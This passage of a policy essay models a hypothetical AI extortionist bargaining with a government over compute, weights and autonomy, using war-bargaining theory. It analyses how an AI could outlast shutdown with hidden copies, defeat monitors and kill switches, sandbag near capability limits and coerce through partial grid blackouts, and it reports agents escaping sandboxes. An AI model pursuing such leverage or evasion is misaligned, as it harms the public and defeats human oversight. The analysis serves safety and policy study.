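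Common knowledge means that each side knows the odds and the costs, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Fearon's model makes a similar assumption, which leaves little room for mistakes. In the example with a slope of 1, people accept a demand for 0.31 but would fight over 0.32, because conceding it would leave them with 5.9 instead of 6. An AI that thought a fight would cost people 2 rather than 1 would demand 0.32 and cause a fight that neither side wanted. It would have to avoid this error dozens of times in a row, although it would also learn something from each accepted demand about what people will put up with.

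The AI and its target may also differ in patience. For example, an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might give each round only half the weight of the one before, while the government it faces is very patient, with a δ of 0.99. If the slope is 0.5, the AI holds 0.30, and people would lose a tenth of the whole stream in a fight, the government will concede only about 0.004 in the first round because it cares so much about later rounds. A series of concessions that small is worth about 0.62 to the AI, while a fight is worth 0.80 minus what the AI would lose by fighting. The AI will therefore fight unless that loss is more than about 0.18. Giving the AI a longer future might make it easier to satisfy with concessions, but would also mean dealing with it for longer.

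One of the three economists later returned to the question in *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024), which notes that the earlier paper did not consider when it would be better to deter an attack. In Levine and Ohanian's model, a challenger makes a small attack that it may follow with a larger one, and the defender doesn't know whether the challenger would be content with the first. Waiting has some value because it lets the defender find out. They give the example of Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met little resistance from outside powers, and made no attempt in the next 49 years to take the Greek part of the island.

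Whether a defender can safely let the first attack pass depends on what challengers expect to happen after the second. If the defender is committed firmly enough to punishing a larger attack, only challengers determined to attack regardless will attack at all. In other cases, only weak defenders let the small attack pass, so the challenger correctly concludes that it can go further.

In Levine and Ohanian's model, a small attack gives the defender information without making the challenger stronger. Giving an AI the chips it first demands, to see whether it comes back for more, would also provide information, but it would make the AI stronger and therefore harder to punish if it did come back. The government would also learn less than it might think, because an AI that stopped after one concession might only be waiting until it had put the chips to use.

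### When a small concession changes the odds abruptly

Fearon's peaceful result depends on the AI being able to demand a slice small enough to be worth conceding. The result fails if p(x) jumps at some threshold, because even a tiny concession that crosses the threshold changes the odds sharply. His examples are rivers, mountain ranges and border fortifications, where losing a little ground can expose a whole country.

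Baliga and Sjöström give a simple version with two levels of strength. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of winning a fight while it holds less than 0.35 of the stake, and a 60% chance once it holds 0.35 or more. It now holds 0.34. A fight would reduce people's payoff by 1 and the AI's by 0.2, and δ is 0.9 for both.

If the AI and people fight now, the AI can expect 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 and people 6 − 1 = 5. The AI's present share is worth only 3.4 to it, so it would rather fight than keep that share. A permanent share of 0.40 would give the AI 4 and people 6, and both would prefer that to fighting. But once the AI holds 0.35 or more, it can get 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 by force, which leaves at most 4.2 for people. Accepting any demand that takes the AI to 0.35 or beyond is therefore worth at most 0.65 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 4.43 to people, less than the 5 they expect from fighting now. So they fight rather than concede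 even one hundredth of the stake, although they would concede six hundredths to an AI that was sure to stop there.

A jump doesn't always lead to a fight. Fearon calls a side "dissatisfied" if it would rather fight than live with its present share forever, and only a dissatisfied AI has a reason to carry out its threat. If the AI's chance of winning below the threshold were 30% instead of 40%, a fight would be worth 2.8 to it and its present share 3.4. People would still refuse to let it cross the threshold, and it would gain nothing by fighting them. The threshold would then protect people, because their refusal is easier to believe when giving way would lose them so much. The government's main problem would be telling a dissatisfied AI from one that is bluffing.

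The jump might exist only in people's minds. Fearon reports political scientist R. Harrison Wagner's suggestion that leaders may not think in smoothly changing probabilities. They may believe they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely be crushed if they gave up any more. If the AI knew this, it would have to treat that threshold as real.

Baliga and Sjöström warn that allowing for jumps in power makes the theory almost too flexible. Anyone can explain peace by saying that power shifted smoothly and war by saying that it jumped, so the explanation means little without an independent reason to expect a jump. A claim that a particular AI resource has a threshold needs the same kind of support.

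### How large the jump must be

In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can start a fight if the players are patient enough. Powell traced this to the model's treatment of fighting as a one-off loss, which becomes a negligible part of the total as the players give more weight to the future. If a fight instead destroys a fixed fraction d of the stake, the loss stays significant however patient they are, and the threshold d/(1 − d) applies again. Powell thought this made the mechanism less common than Fearon's version implied, because real borders have many small barriers but jumps large enough to pass the threshold are less plausible.

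That threshold again assumes that the side losing power makes the offers. Suppose the AI has 0.30 of the stake and a 40% chance of winning, a fight would destroy a fifth of the stake, and δ is 0.9. Suppose also that any further concession, however small, would cause a jump in the AI's chance of winning. If people make the offers, they will concede unless the jump is larger than about 0.28. But if the AI makes the demands, and so takes everything saved by avoiding a fight, people will fight over a jump of little more than 0.03.

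An AI that dictates terms can therefore do worse than one that waits for offers. With a jump of 0.10, people who expected to make the later offers would concede, and the AI would eventually have 0.40 of the stake. If they expected the AI to issue ultimatums, they would fight, and its expected share would be only 0.32. The AI would do better to give up its power to make demands, but it would have to convince people that it had done so.

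### When the resource comes in large blocks

Even with a smooth power curve, the AI may be unable to ask for a small concession because what it wants can't be divided. Suppose the rest of the stake consists of two data centres, each worth 0.35, and the AI can use a data centre only if it controls the whole site. The AI holds 0.30 and has a 40% chance of winning a fight. The costs are the same as in the two-level example, so the AI can expect 3.8 from a fight and people can expect 5.

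The AI is dissatisfied because its share of 0.30 is worth only 3 to it. But if people gave up one data centre, they would keep only 0.35, worth at most 3.5, so they refuse and the AI fights. Any permanent share for the AI between 0.38 and 0.50 would have been better for both than fighting, but the blocks are too large to allow such a split.

Smaller blocks don't necessarily solve the problem. Fearon shows that people who care enough about the future will refuse to give up even one block, however small, because any fixed loss of power then outweighs the one-time damage from a fight. The outcome again depends on whether one side is dissatisfied. If neither is, the present division remains.

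In his examples, this makes moderate imbalances of power the dangerous ones. Sides that are roughly equal have little reason to fight, and a very weak side has little hope of winning. When the imbalance is moderate, the smaller side starts the fight under defence dominance, because it is stronger than its share would suggest, and the larger side starts it under offence dominance.

Powell doubts that indivisibility is a separate cause of war, because two sides that can't divide something can still draw lots for it. In the earlier example, the AI had a 30% chance of winning and fighting would destroy a fifth of the stake. The two sides could instead draw lots, with a 30% chance that the AI gets everything. This would be worth 0.30 to the AI and 0.70 to people, compared with 0.24 and 0.56 from a fight. But the loser could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway, so on Powell's view a data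 centre that can't be split presents another commitment problem.

A government may be able to get around the difficulty more simply by dividing access to a data centre by time, or by offering something else that comes in smaller units. Fearon's result suggests that small concessions would make a fight less likely, but if the AI's power rises steeply with the resources it holds, they would also make it easier for the AI to take everything.

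### Slow growth that continues without further payment

Large, sudden shifts in power can lead to war, but Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts can also cause a preventive war if they persist for long enough. Powell's condition compares one round with the next, so it can miss a change that builds up over many rounds.

Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the stake, and the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.30 to 0.80 in ten equal steps of 0.05. Each step is far below the threshold of 0.25. But with δ at 0.99, people can expect 56 from fighting now, out of a stream worth 100. If they wait, the AI will eventually be able to insist on 0.64 of the stake. Even if it let them keep the whole stake for the ten rounds before that, peace would be worth only about 42 to them. No believable offer could make up the difference, so they fight.

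Krainin also found that a shift may cause a war only after some delay. If the AI's strength will barely change for several years and then climb steeply, people have little reason to suffer the losses of a fight now when they could wait and fight just before the climb. A long peace after a concession is therefore weak evidence that the concession was safe.

This is consistent with Fearon's result. In his model, the AI grows stronger only when people concede something, and it can ask for so little at a time that they don't fight. When its power also grows for other reasons, neither side can adjust the size of each increase. This could happen through research by other developers or because an AI used a single concession to improve itself. A few racks of chips might add almost nothing to its chance of winning in the first round and a great deal by the tenth. Patient people facing such a demand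 would need to estimate all the growth that the concession would set off, because they might never receive a second demand that they could refuse.

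## How much leverage compute, weights and autonomy add

Nobody has measured how much giving an AI compute, weights or autonomy would raise its chance of winning a fight with people. Researchers have measured some related effects, mostly of compute, such as how much faster a large team of AI agents finishes a job than a small one. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. For weights and autonomy, a government would have to rely more on reasoning about what the AI could do with them, whether people could take them back, and whether anyone would see how the AI used them.

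### Compute as extra copies

An AI with more chips can run more copies of itself, let each copy reason for longer, and run the experiments that developers use to build better models.

Some of the clearest public figures on what extra copies of an AI add come from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete proof of that theorem whose every step a computer can check. Dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later, a team of 1,000 agents did the job again in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering it.

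The second team was about nine times faster with at least ten times as many agents, if "dozens" means fewer than 100. But it also had a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the first project. The amount the agents wrote helps separate these effects. The first team wrote roughly 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and the second a third as many, so the second team's output per hour was only about three times higher. The rest of the speed-up came from having less to write, which was probably due more to the better model and the head start than to the number of agents.

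Extra copies of an AI bring diminishing returns whenever some steps have to wait for others. If agents must do a tenth of a job one step at a time, ten copies can finish it about five times faster than one, 100 copies can finish it about nine times faster, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The copies also need organising. In the first Fermat project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work. When Martin's team put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to work as equals with no clear hierarchy.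 The 1,000-agent team had a hierarchy, with one lead and 999 helpers.

Some parts of a fight with people might resemble the Fermat project, although the fight would not come with a list of statements to prove and a program to check each answer. Copies of an AI could easily divide up a search of thousands of computer systems for a security flaw, and a successful break-in would be easy to recognize. A thousand copies would help much less with winning an engineer's trust or deciding when to attack.

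Extra chips can also make each copy faster. The fast mode described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) produces text up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price per token, so customers pay up to five times as much per hour. If prices reflect the hardware used, running a copy faster produces less text per chip. An AI might still choose speed while engineers were trying to shut it down.

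### Gradual and sudden gains from compute

Research on "scaling laws", which Goldstein summarises, found that each tenfold increase in training compute reduces a language model's errors by a similar proportion. A gift that doubled the AI's training compute would be less than a third of one such step, so the AI's average ability should rise smoothly and rather slowly.

Particular abilities can improve suddenly as training compute increases. Goldstein cites a 2022 study by Wei and colleagues in which models trained with more compute suddenly improved on various tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its own assessment. If a fight depended on one ability, such as breaking into a certain type of control system, the AI's chance of winning could jump while its average test score barely changed.

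Extra compute helps the AI to the extent that it gains on the compute people could use against it. Suppose its odds of winning were proportional to the ratio between the two. To go from a 30% chance of winning to 55%, the point at which people in the earlier example should refuse, it would need nearly three times as much compute if people's supply stayed the same. A few racks might be enough for an AI running on a handful of stolen machines, but would fall far short for one that already fills a large data centre. The total supply of compute is enormous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a critic's list that credits Anthropic alone with deals for $500 billion of compute. But a government could move little of that into defending a grid at short notice, whereas the AI could use every chip it had for the attack.

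An AI might gain more by using its chips for research than for fighting. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to non-public data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Outsiders can't check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

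The doubling also took place inside a rich company with many human researchers. An extortionist with one block of chips would lack that money and staff, and might get much less from the same models. But research takes time to produce results, so a government might see no change for months and then face a much stronger AI.

An AI that promised to stop at one block of chips could keep its promise and still end up with the equivalent of several by making its software more efficient. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that, in just under four weeks, a Claude model rewrote more than 30 biology programs to run about four times faster on average. Those were specialised scientific programs, and the AI's own software might have less room for improvement.

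### Chips that people can switch off

A government can easily take compute back if it owns the building. If the AI breaks its promise, engineers can cut the power and stop the extra copies of the AI. If the chips are somewhere the AI controls, perhaps behind locks and guards it has paid for, the government would have to fight to get them back. Chips rented from a cloud company in another country fall in between, since the government would have to persuade the company or its regulators to act.

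Even a complete switch-off recovers only the chips. The AI may have spent six months finding security flaws, collecting passwords or training a more capable successor, and it keeps whatever it has stored elsewhere. The longer the AI has had the chips, the less a switch-off takes away. A later section covers payments that use revocable compute.

People can also monitor activity on their own machines. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent worked in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with no internet connection. An automatic check examined every command before it ran, and a second system reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Close monitoring is therefore feasible for a large team, although nobody has reported that this team tried to evade it. An extortionist would have a strong reason to demand chips without such controls, which would mean asking for autonomy as well as compute.

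### Weights and the end of shutdown

An AI that held its own weights would be much harder to get rid of, though no cleverer. As long as every copy runs on the developer's machines, people can punish a broken promise by switching the AI off. If one copy escapes, they may permanently lose that sanction.

The loss depends on how well people can find copies. Suppose they have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. They would find all of ten copies only 35% of the time, and all of fifty about 0.5% of the time. In the earlier example, people could expect 0.56 of the stake from a fight. If any surviving copy could eventually win everything back, ten hidden copies would reduce that to about 0.20.

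An AI can't usefully give weights back, because it can keep a copy. It also can't prove that it hasn't kept one, so even an AI that sincerely wanted to undo the deal couldn't show that it had. Chips are easier to return, because the AI can't keep a copy of them.

People might notice the transfer of a large model's weights because the file is very big. Developers try to prevent such transfers altogether, and Anthropic's report lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions, separately from the monitoring that detects them. If people agreed to a transfer, they would then have little left to monitor except the hardware on which copies might run.

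The assumption that any surviving copy wins is pessimistic. A copy of a model's weights can't run without chips, electricity and someone to pay for them, and it becomes outdated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, so a stolen model that couldn't train a successor might soon face much better models working for people. An escaped copy would be most dangerous early on, or if it also had enough compute to keep improving.

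### Whether models can keep themselves running

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of whether AI agents could run without their developers' permission and stay running. METR calls this "rogue deployment". According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust, meaning that people who went looking for it would probably have been able to stop it.

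That assessment covered only the month to mid-March 2026 and only agents inside the companies that built them. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. To keep running on outside hardware, an agent would also need to work steadily for weeks, but people would be trying to stop it and it would have no test to show whether its hiding place was good enough. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes much further and warns that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt other people.

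Evaluations like METR's may also understate what a concession would do. A rogue AI normally has to get hold of its weights, find hardware and hide from its developer, and failure at any of these can end the attempt. A government that hands over the weights and a data centre completes the first two steps for it. An AI with no realistic chance of escaping could still be able to run itself on machines that somebody gave it.

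URIBurner's summary also gives a catch rate of over 80% for the companies' monitors in artificial scenarios. At exactly 80%, an agent that made ten separate attempts to get a copy out would almost certainly trigger at least one alarm, but would also have an 89% chance of getting at least one attempt past the monitors. The monitors can keep a copy from getting out if the first alarm comes before the first success and people respond by shutting everything down, but they are little help if people respond after a copy has left.

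### Autonomy and the argument that no compromise is possible

Goldstein argues that the hardest bargains between AIs and humans would be about power itself. His first example is a right to self-improvement. Nearly any AI would want this right, whatever its goals, and people would want to withhold it because of the power it would bring. In his view, "no obvious compromise is possible", because even limited self-improvement would shift some power.

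His second example is an off-switch. An AI that lets people install one has agreed to become weaker, so it faces the same problem people face when they hand over chips. People might promise to use the switch only in an emergency, but once it worked they would have less reason to keep that promise. If the AI instead demands that people remove an existing switch, people are back in the weaker position.

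Goldstein is right that any such bargain shifts power, but a bargain may still work because permissions come in degrees. A government could let an AI spend up to $1,000 without approval, act freely for an hour before someone reviewed the record, or run its own data centre without connecting it to the internet. Each permission would shift power a little, and in the earlier model people do better to accept a small shift than to fight over it. Goldstein cites Fearon's result that gradual shifts leave room for peaceful bargaining.

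His argument is stronger where a small change in the rules has a large effect. Suppose an AI asks for notice before any shutdown and would need six hours to copy its weights to outside machines. Five hours' notice would give it very little, but seven might make shutdown useless. The two sides could bargain over the notice period in increments as small as they liked, yet nearly all of the power would shift at a single threshold, and people might not know where it was.

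Self-improvement poses a different problem because limiting its speed doesn't limit the total. A rule that let an AI improve by 5% a month, on an agreed scale, would allow it to double in a little over 14 months. A workable compromise would need a ceiling and a reliable way to tell when the AI had reached it. Kinniment and colleagues found that research abilities were improving fast and getting harder to measure. An AI close to its ceiling would have a motive to do badly on purpose, which would make measurement harder still.

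"No obvious compromise" seems too strong for most permissions and about right for a few. Spending limits and review periods are probably negotiable, but a compromise is much harder to see for an off-switch that works only when the AI allows it.

### What people can recover after granting autonomy

A permission is only a rule, so a government can withdraw it in an afternoon, but undoing what the AI did while it had the permission could take years. The AI may have opened bank accounts, signed contracts, hired people who don't know they work for an AI, or left copies of itself on other machines. People may also have come to depend on it. If the AI has run the grid for five years and the human operators have retired, withdrawing its permissions could cause the blackout that the government granted them to avoid.

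If the autonomy an AI wins includes freedom from monitoring, people also lose the evidence they would use to judge whether it is keeping its promise. Two otherwise identical deals could therefore differ greatly in safety, depending on whether people keep access to the AI's records.

Recent incidents suggest that people can miss a lot even when they have granted no such freedom. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) lists three major cases in which agents escaped their sandboxes and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. They made some edits from an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue", and nothing in the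 account suggests that they were trying to gain power over anyone. But people who are slow to notice agents collaborating on a wiki would probably also be slow to notice a broken promise.

### Thresholds that could change the odds abruptly

As an earlier section showed, a sudden jump in the AI's chance of winning is much harder to bargain over than a gradual rise, and anyone who predicts a jump needs an independent reason for it. The most convincing reason is that the AI could become able to survive shutdown. Before then, people can end a conflict by turning off machines they own, but afterwards they have to hunt for copies running elsewhere. Weights and a little outside hardware might be enough to give the AI this ability, which makes weights dangerous to concede even in a deal that looks small. How sudden the jump is depends on how well people can find those copies, as the figures on hidden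 copies showed.

The evidence so far seems to show AI research being automated gradually, though this too is often described as a threshold. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, agreed that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research, partly because tests indicated that the latest one couldn't do key parts of the work. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed research up substantially before automating it fully. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it still judged the catastrophic risk from them to be low.

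The last few percent of research tasks that AI takes over may add far more speed than the first quarter. Suppose AI does some share of the tasks instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes twice as fast if AI does half the tasks, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. According to the critic's list that Mowshowitz reprints, Claude is "leading" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, which on this simple arithmetic would speed research up by about a third. METR's higher estimate might reflect the help AI gives on tasks it doesn't lead, though the two figures may not be comparable.

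The value of extra chips depends on how much of the research AI can do. While people still do much of it, their pace limits what extra chips can add. When AI can do nearly all of it, the supply of chips for experiments may become the main limit, and the same block of chips could add much more power than it would today. A concession that is safe one year might be a serious mistake two years later, even if the AI asks for the same thing.

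The third candidate is the ability to run without human labour. Today's AI systems rely on people to generate electricity, repair cooling systems and manufacture chips, so an AI that ruined the economy would damage its own supplies. According to Anthropic's announcement of its November models, they designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but this is far from operating a power station. No single concession on the list would make an AI independent of human labour. That independence may matter less than it appears to, since an AI with money and permission to sign contracts could hire people. It would need some willing workers, and most of them might not know whom they were working for.

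### What keeps the risk low at present

How much this should worry a government depends partly on why current systems seem fairly safe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training would hold. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

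Granting an AI resources would weaken the argument that it is safe because it can't do enough damage. More chips may let it do more. Giving it its weights would spare it a theft it might have bungled, and autonomy would remove some of the monitoring that might have caught it. A model that is safe because it has no harmful goals would still be safe with more chips, but an extortionist has shown that it is willing to threaten people, so the government can't count on it being well-meaning.

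Resources don't remove every limit. If a model can't plan a long deception, running a thousand copies of it may not help, and more resources might not fix some of the weaknesses METR relied on. A government would need to know which limits come from the model itself and which come from its circumstances, but the usual tests aren't designed to separate them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there aren't even settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine or seize control. Jurkovic and colleagues also describe their review as fairly light, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

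### Demands that look harmless one at a time

The three resources give an AI more leverage together than separately. Weights can't run without compute, and people can monitor and switch off the compute if the AI lacks autonomy. An AI with all three can run wherever it chooses, unobserved, for as long as it can pay its running costs.

Suppose an AI starts with a 30% chance of winning a fight. Hosted chips raise that to 35%, the removal of monitoring raises it to 45%, and the weights raise it to 65%. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the stake, the government should refuse any single demand that raises the AI's chance by more than 25 percentage points. Each of these rises is smaller than that, so a government that judged every demand separately would grant all three. It would end up with 48% of the stake, but it could have expected 56% if it had refused at the start. These numbers are invented,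 but the pattern doesn't depend closely on them. The early demands look minor because the AI can't yet make full use of what it gets, and by the time it makes the last one, the government is too weak to gain by fighting.

The table sets out how the three differ. None of the measurements is of an AI's chance of winning a fight.

| | Compute | Weights | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it helps the AI | More copies, faster work and faster research | The AI can outlast the developer's machines | The AI can act without approval or out of sight |
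| Gradual or sudden gain | Mostly gradual, though single abilities may jump | Probably sudden, depending on how well people can find copies | Gradual for most permissions, sudden for a few |
| Can people take it back? | Yes, on their own machines, but not what the chips have already produced | No | The permission, yes; its consequences, often not |
| Can people see its use? | Mostly, if they own and monitor the machines | Hardly at all once a copy has left | Less with every limit on monitoring |
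| Measured | 1,000 agents needed 28.7 hours for a proof that took dozens of agents 11 days, with a newer model and a head start | No direct measurement here; METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start a rogue deployment but not make it robust | No measurement of power gained, only incidents of agents exceeding their permissions |
| Conjecture | How far extra chips would change the odds in a fight | How long an escaped copy could survive and keep up with newer models | Which permissions would tip the balance |

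## Concessions designed to leave the balance of power in place

A government that has to concede something to an AI extortionist may still be able to choose what form the concession takes. It could lend the AI chips that the government can switch off, ask the AI to give up some other source of strength in exchange, or hand over something of little use in a fight. Any of these could pass the test for restraint, which is that the AI does at least as well by keeping the deal as by fighting. But each depends on something that people may be unable to check.

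### Instalments that people can stop

If a government lends chips to an AI a month at a time, the AI loses all the remaining months if it attacks, whereas a government that hands the chips over for good has nothing left to withhold. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) compares the two kinds of payment in a model where one country can start a war at any moment and another can pay it to hold off, changing the rate of payment whenever it likes. After a single large payment, the aggressor can still go to war, perhaps with better prospects than before. If the payments continue, the aggressor holds off as long as those still to come are worth more to it than a war.

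A stream of payments can keep the peace even if it makes the aggressor stronger. In one of their examples, an aggressor that receives c a year could go to war and secure 1 + c/(c + 1) a year from then on. War is worth 1 a year to it if it receives nothing and 1.5 a year if it receives 1, so payments do strengthen it, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The payments therefore have to rise, but only until they equal what a war would bring:

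b = 1 + b/(b + 1).

This rearranges to b² − b − 1 = 0, so the payments level off at about 1.62.

These payments can start much lower because the aggressor knows they will rise. If they begin at zero and the aggressor discounts the future at 10% a year, they pass 1 after about six years and 1.5 after about ten. At every moment the aggressor does just as well by waiting as by attacking. The whole stream is worth no more to it than a war at the outset, so the side that pays keeps everything saved by avoiding the war.

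Whether the payments level off depends on the shape of the curve. If war brought the aggressor 1 + c, always 1 more than the current payment, the payments would have to rise by 0.1 a year for ever.

### Metered compute

In this example, the aggressor goes to war with all the strength it gained from the payments it received. People who rent chips to an AI, however, might be able to take away the strength those chips provide just as the fight begins.

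Suppose, as in the earlier worst case, that the chips would raise the AI's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, that a fight would destroy a fifth of the stake, and that the AI has promised to stop at a share of 0.30. If people can switch the chips off when the AI attacks, its chance of winning drops back to 30%. The table shows how much difference the switch makes.

| Chance that the switch works | AI's chance of winning | AI's fallback | Promise to stop at 0.30 |
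|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.24 | Holds |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.27 | Holds |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.32 | Fails |
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.56 | Fails |

The promise holds if the switch works at least about 81% of the time. Engineers could probably meet that standard in a building the government owned.

But switching off the chips doesn't undo what the AI has already done with them. If that work had raised its chance of winning without the chips above 37.5%, the promise would fail even with a perfect switch. Schwarz and Sonin's model doesn't include this effect, because the aggressor's strength depends on the current rate of payment, not the total received. An AI could keep getting stronger from a constant supply of chips, and then the payments needed to keep the peace might never level off. To prevent that, people would have to control what the AI ran on the chips as well as how many it had.

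An AI that rents chips also has a strong reason to make the switch ineffective. It could arrange backup power, find another supplier, or take on work that people can't do without, so that cutting it off would hurt them too. Once it succeeds, it effectively owns the chips for the price of the rent, and its fallback rises from 0.24 to 0.56.

Renting may still be worthwhile for people who expect to lose the switch eventually. They would keep 0.70 until then and 0.44 afterwards, compared with 0.56 from fighting at the start. If they discount the future at 5% a year, renting is better as long as they expect the switch to last more than about 12 years. They could test the switch with short outages on dates agreed in advance, although a clever AI might let the tests succeed even if it could defeat the switch.

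People need to watch how much the AI depends on them, which isn't the same as how capable it is. In Mohseni's model, an AI with no concern for people, and nothing to fear from a conflict with them, will give up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without their help. If it could produce 70% as much on its own, people could get at most 30% of the resources, however capable it is. A government that measured only the AI's test scores could miss a fall in its dependence, such as when it finds a second source of chips.

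Instalments also give the AI a reason to keep its threat. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, the weaker country pays only because it believes that stopping would start a war. The AI would know that if it gave up control of the grid, the government could stop paying. So a stream of payments works best while the AI can still black out the grid, even though the government is paying to escape that threat.

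### When the later payments hurt too much

The calculations for the two countries assumed that every unit of payment hurts the payer equally. But most payers can spare the first unit more easily than the tenth, and most recipients also value the first more. Schwarz and Sonin show that this diminishing marginal utility can make a peaceful deal impossible.

In one example, an aggressor that receives c can go to war and be certain of an income of c + 2 ever after. Both sides value an income of c at −e^(−c), so extra income matters less and less as a side grows richer, and losses become rapidly more painful as it grows poorer. Each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. To keep the aggressor from attacking, the payments must rise by (e² − 1) × 0.1, or about 0.64, every period, forever. Each rise nearly doubles the payer's pain, while discounting reduces the next period's weight by only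 a tenth. The payer's total discounted pain is therefore infinite, and it would rather fight at once, however much the war destroys.

The result holds only if payments never level off and the payer suffers more with each one. If the same payer faced the earlier aggressor, whose payments stop rising at 1.62, a deal would be possible whenever war destroyed at least 0.62 a period. In a war at the outset, the payer would lose 1 to the aggressor plus whatever the war destroyed, so it would do better to pay.

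This is compatible with the earlier finding that people who dread losing everything will concede faster, because the danger lies in a different place. In the earlier case, people conceded to put off the gamble of a fight. Here the outcome of war is certain, and the concessions ruin the payer. A government dealing with an AI could face both dangers, and the theory doesn't establish which would matter more to it.

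### Brinkmanship

The comparison between a stream and a lump sum assumes that the AI has only two options, a full attack or none. If a full attack would leave the AI worse off than doing nothing, people have no reason to pay, because they know it won't carry out the threat. Schwarz and Sonin found that this changes if the aggressor can use brinkmanship, their term for small steps that only risk a war.

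Suppose a total blackout would leave people worse off by the equivalent of 10 a year, and the AI worse off by 5 a year because people would hunt it down. The AI can't extract anything by threatening the blackout itself. But it can demand 8 a year and, whenever people refuse, visibly disable some of the grid's safety systems, with a 10% chance of setting off the blackout. If it let a refusal pass, people would stop believing its threats and it would get nothing from then on. Taking the risk gives it a 90% chance of 8 and a 10% chance of losing 5, an average of 6.7, so it would take the risk after every refusal. People who kept refusing would eventually suffer the blackout and lose 10 a year, so they pay the 8.

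In the model, an aggressor with this option can extract almost as much as the victim stands to lose. Schwarz and Sonin illustrate this with Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who held secret papers about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them would have ruined him as well as the king, so his threat to publish wasn't believable at first. He then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the correspondence and hints about the rest. France gave him an allowance and let him stay in England.

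An AI inside a grid would be well placed to do the same. It could black out one suburb for an hour, or leak a few passwords. Metering does little to prevent this because it discourages a full attack, which the AI in this example never wanted.

The model's assumptions don't guarantee that brinkmanship works. They also allow an outcome in which people never concede anything, and others in which the aggressor provokes a crisis every few years. The model leaves out any effect of the concessions on the balance of power, so it can't show how fast an AI that practised brinkmanship would gain power. The result no longer holds if the blackmailer can do harm only a limited number of times. Its last threat would be empty, since carrying it out would leave the blackmailer worse off, with no later concessions to gain. The victim would then have no reason to give in to the threat before it, and so on back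 to the first. Engineers who closed most of the AI's routes into the grid might therefore reduce what it could demand well before they locked it out.

Metering does let people take small steps of their own. Schwarz and Sonin compare a manager who can only fire a worker with one who can also impose minor penalties, and find that the second can get more effort from the same worker. A government that rents out chips can respond to an hour's blackout by withdrawing 5% of them for a week. If it had sold the chips, it would have to choose between ignoring the blackout and starting a fight. Schwarz and Sonin don't consider a contest in which both sides can take small steps, so it isn't clear which side would have the advantage.

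### Asking the AI to give something up

People could also let the AI have its chips and ask it to become weaker in some other way. Chadefaux thinks theories of preventive war overlook this option, in which the rising side gives up some of its future strength now. He modelled it by letting each offer cover both a division of the prize and a division of the resources that win wars.

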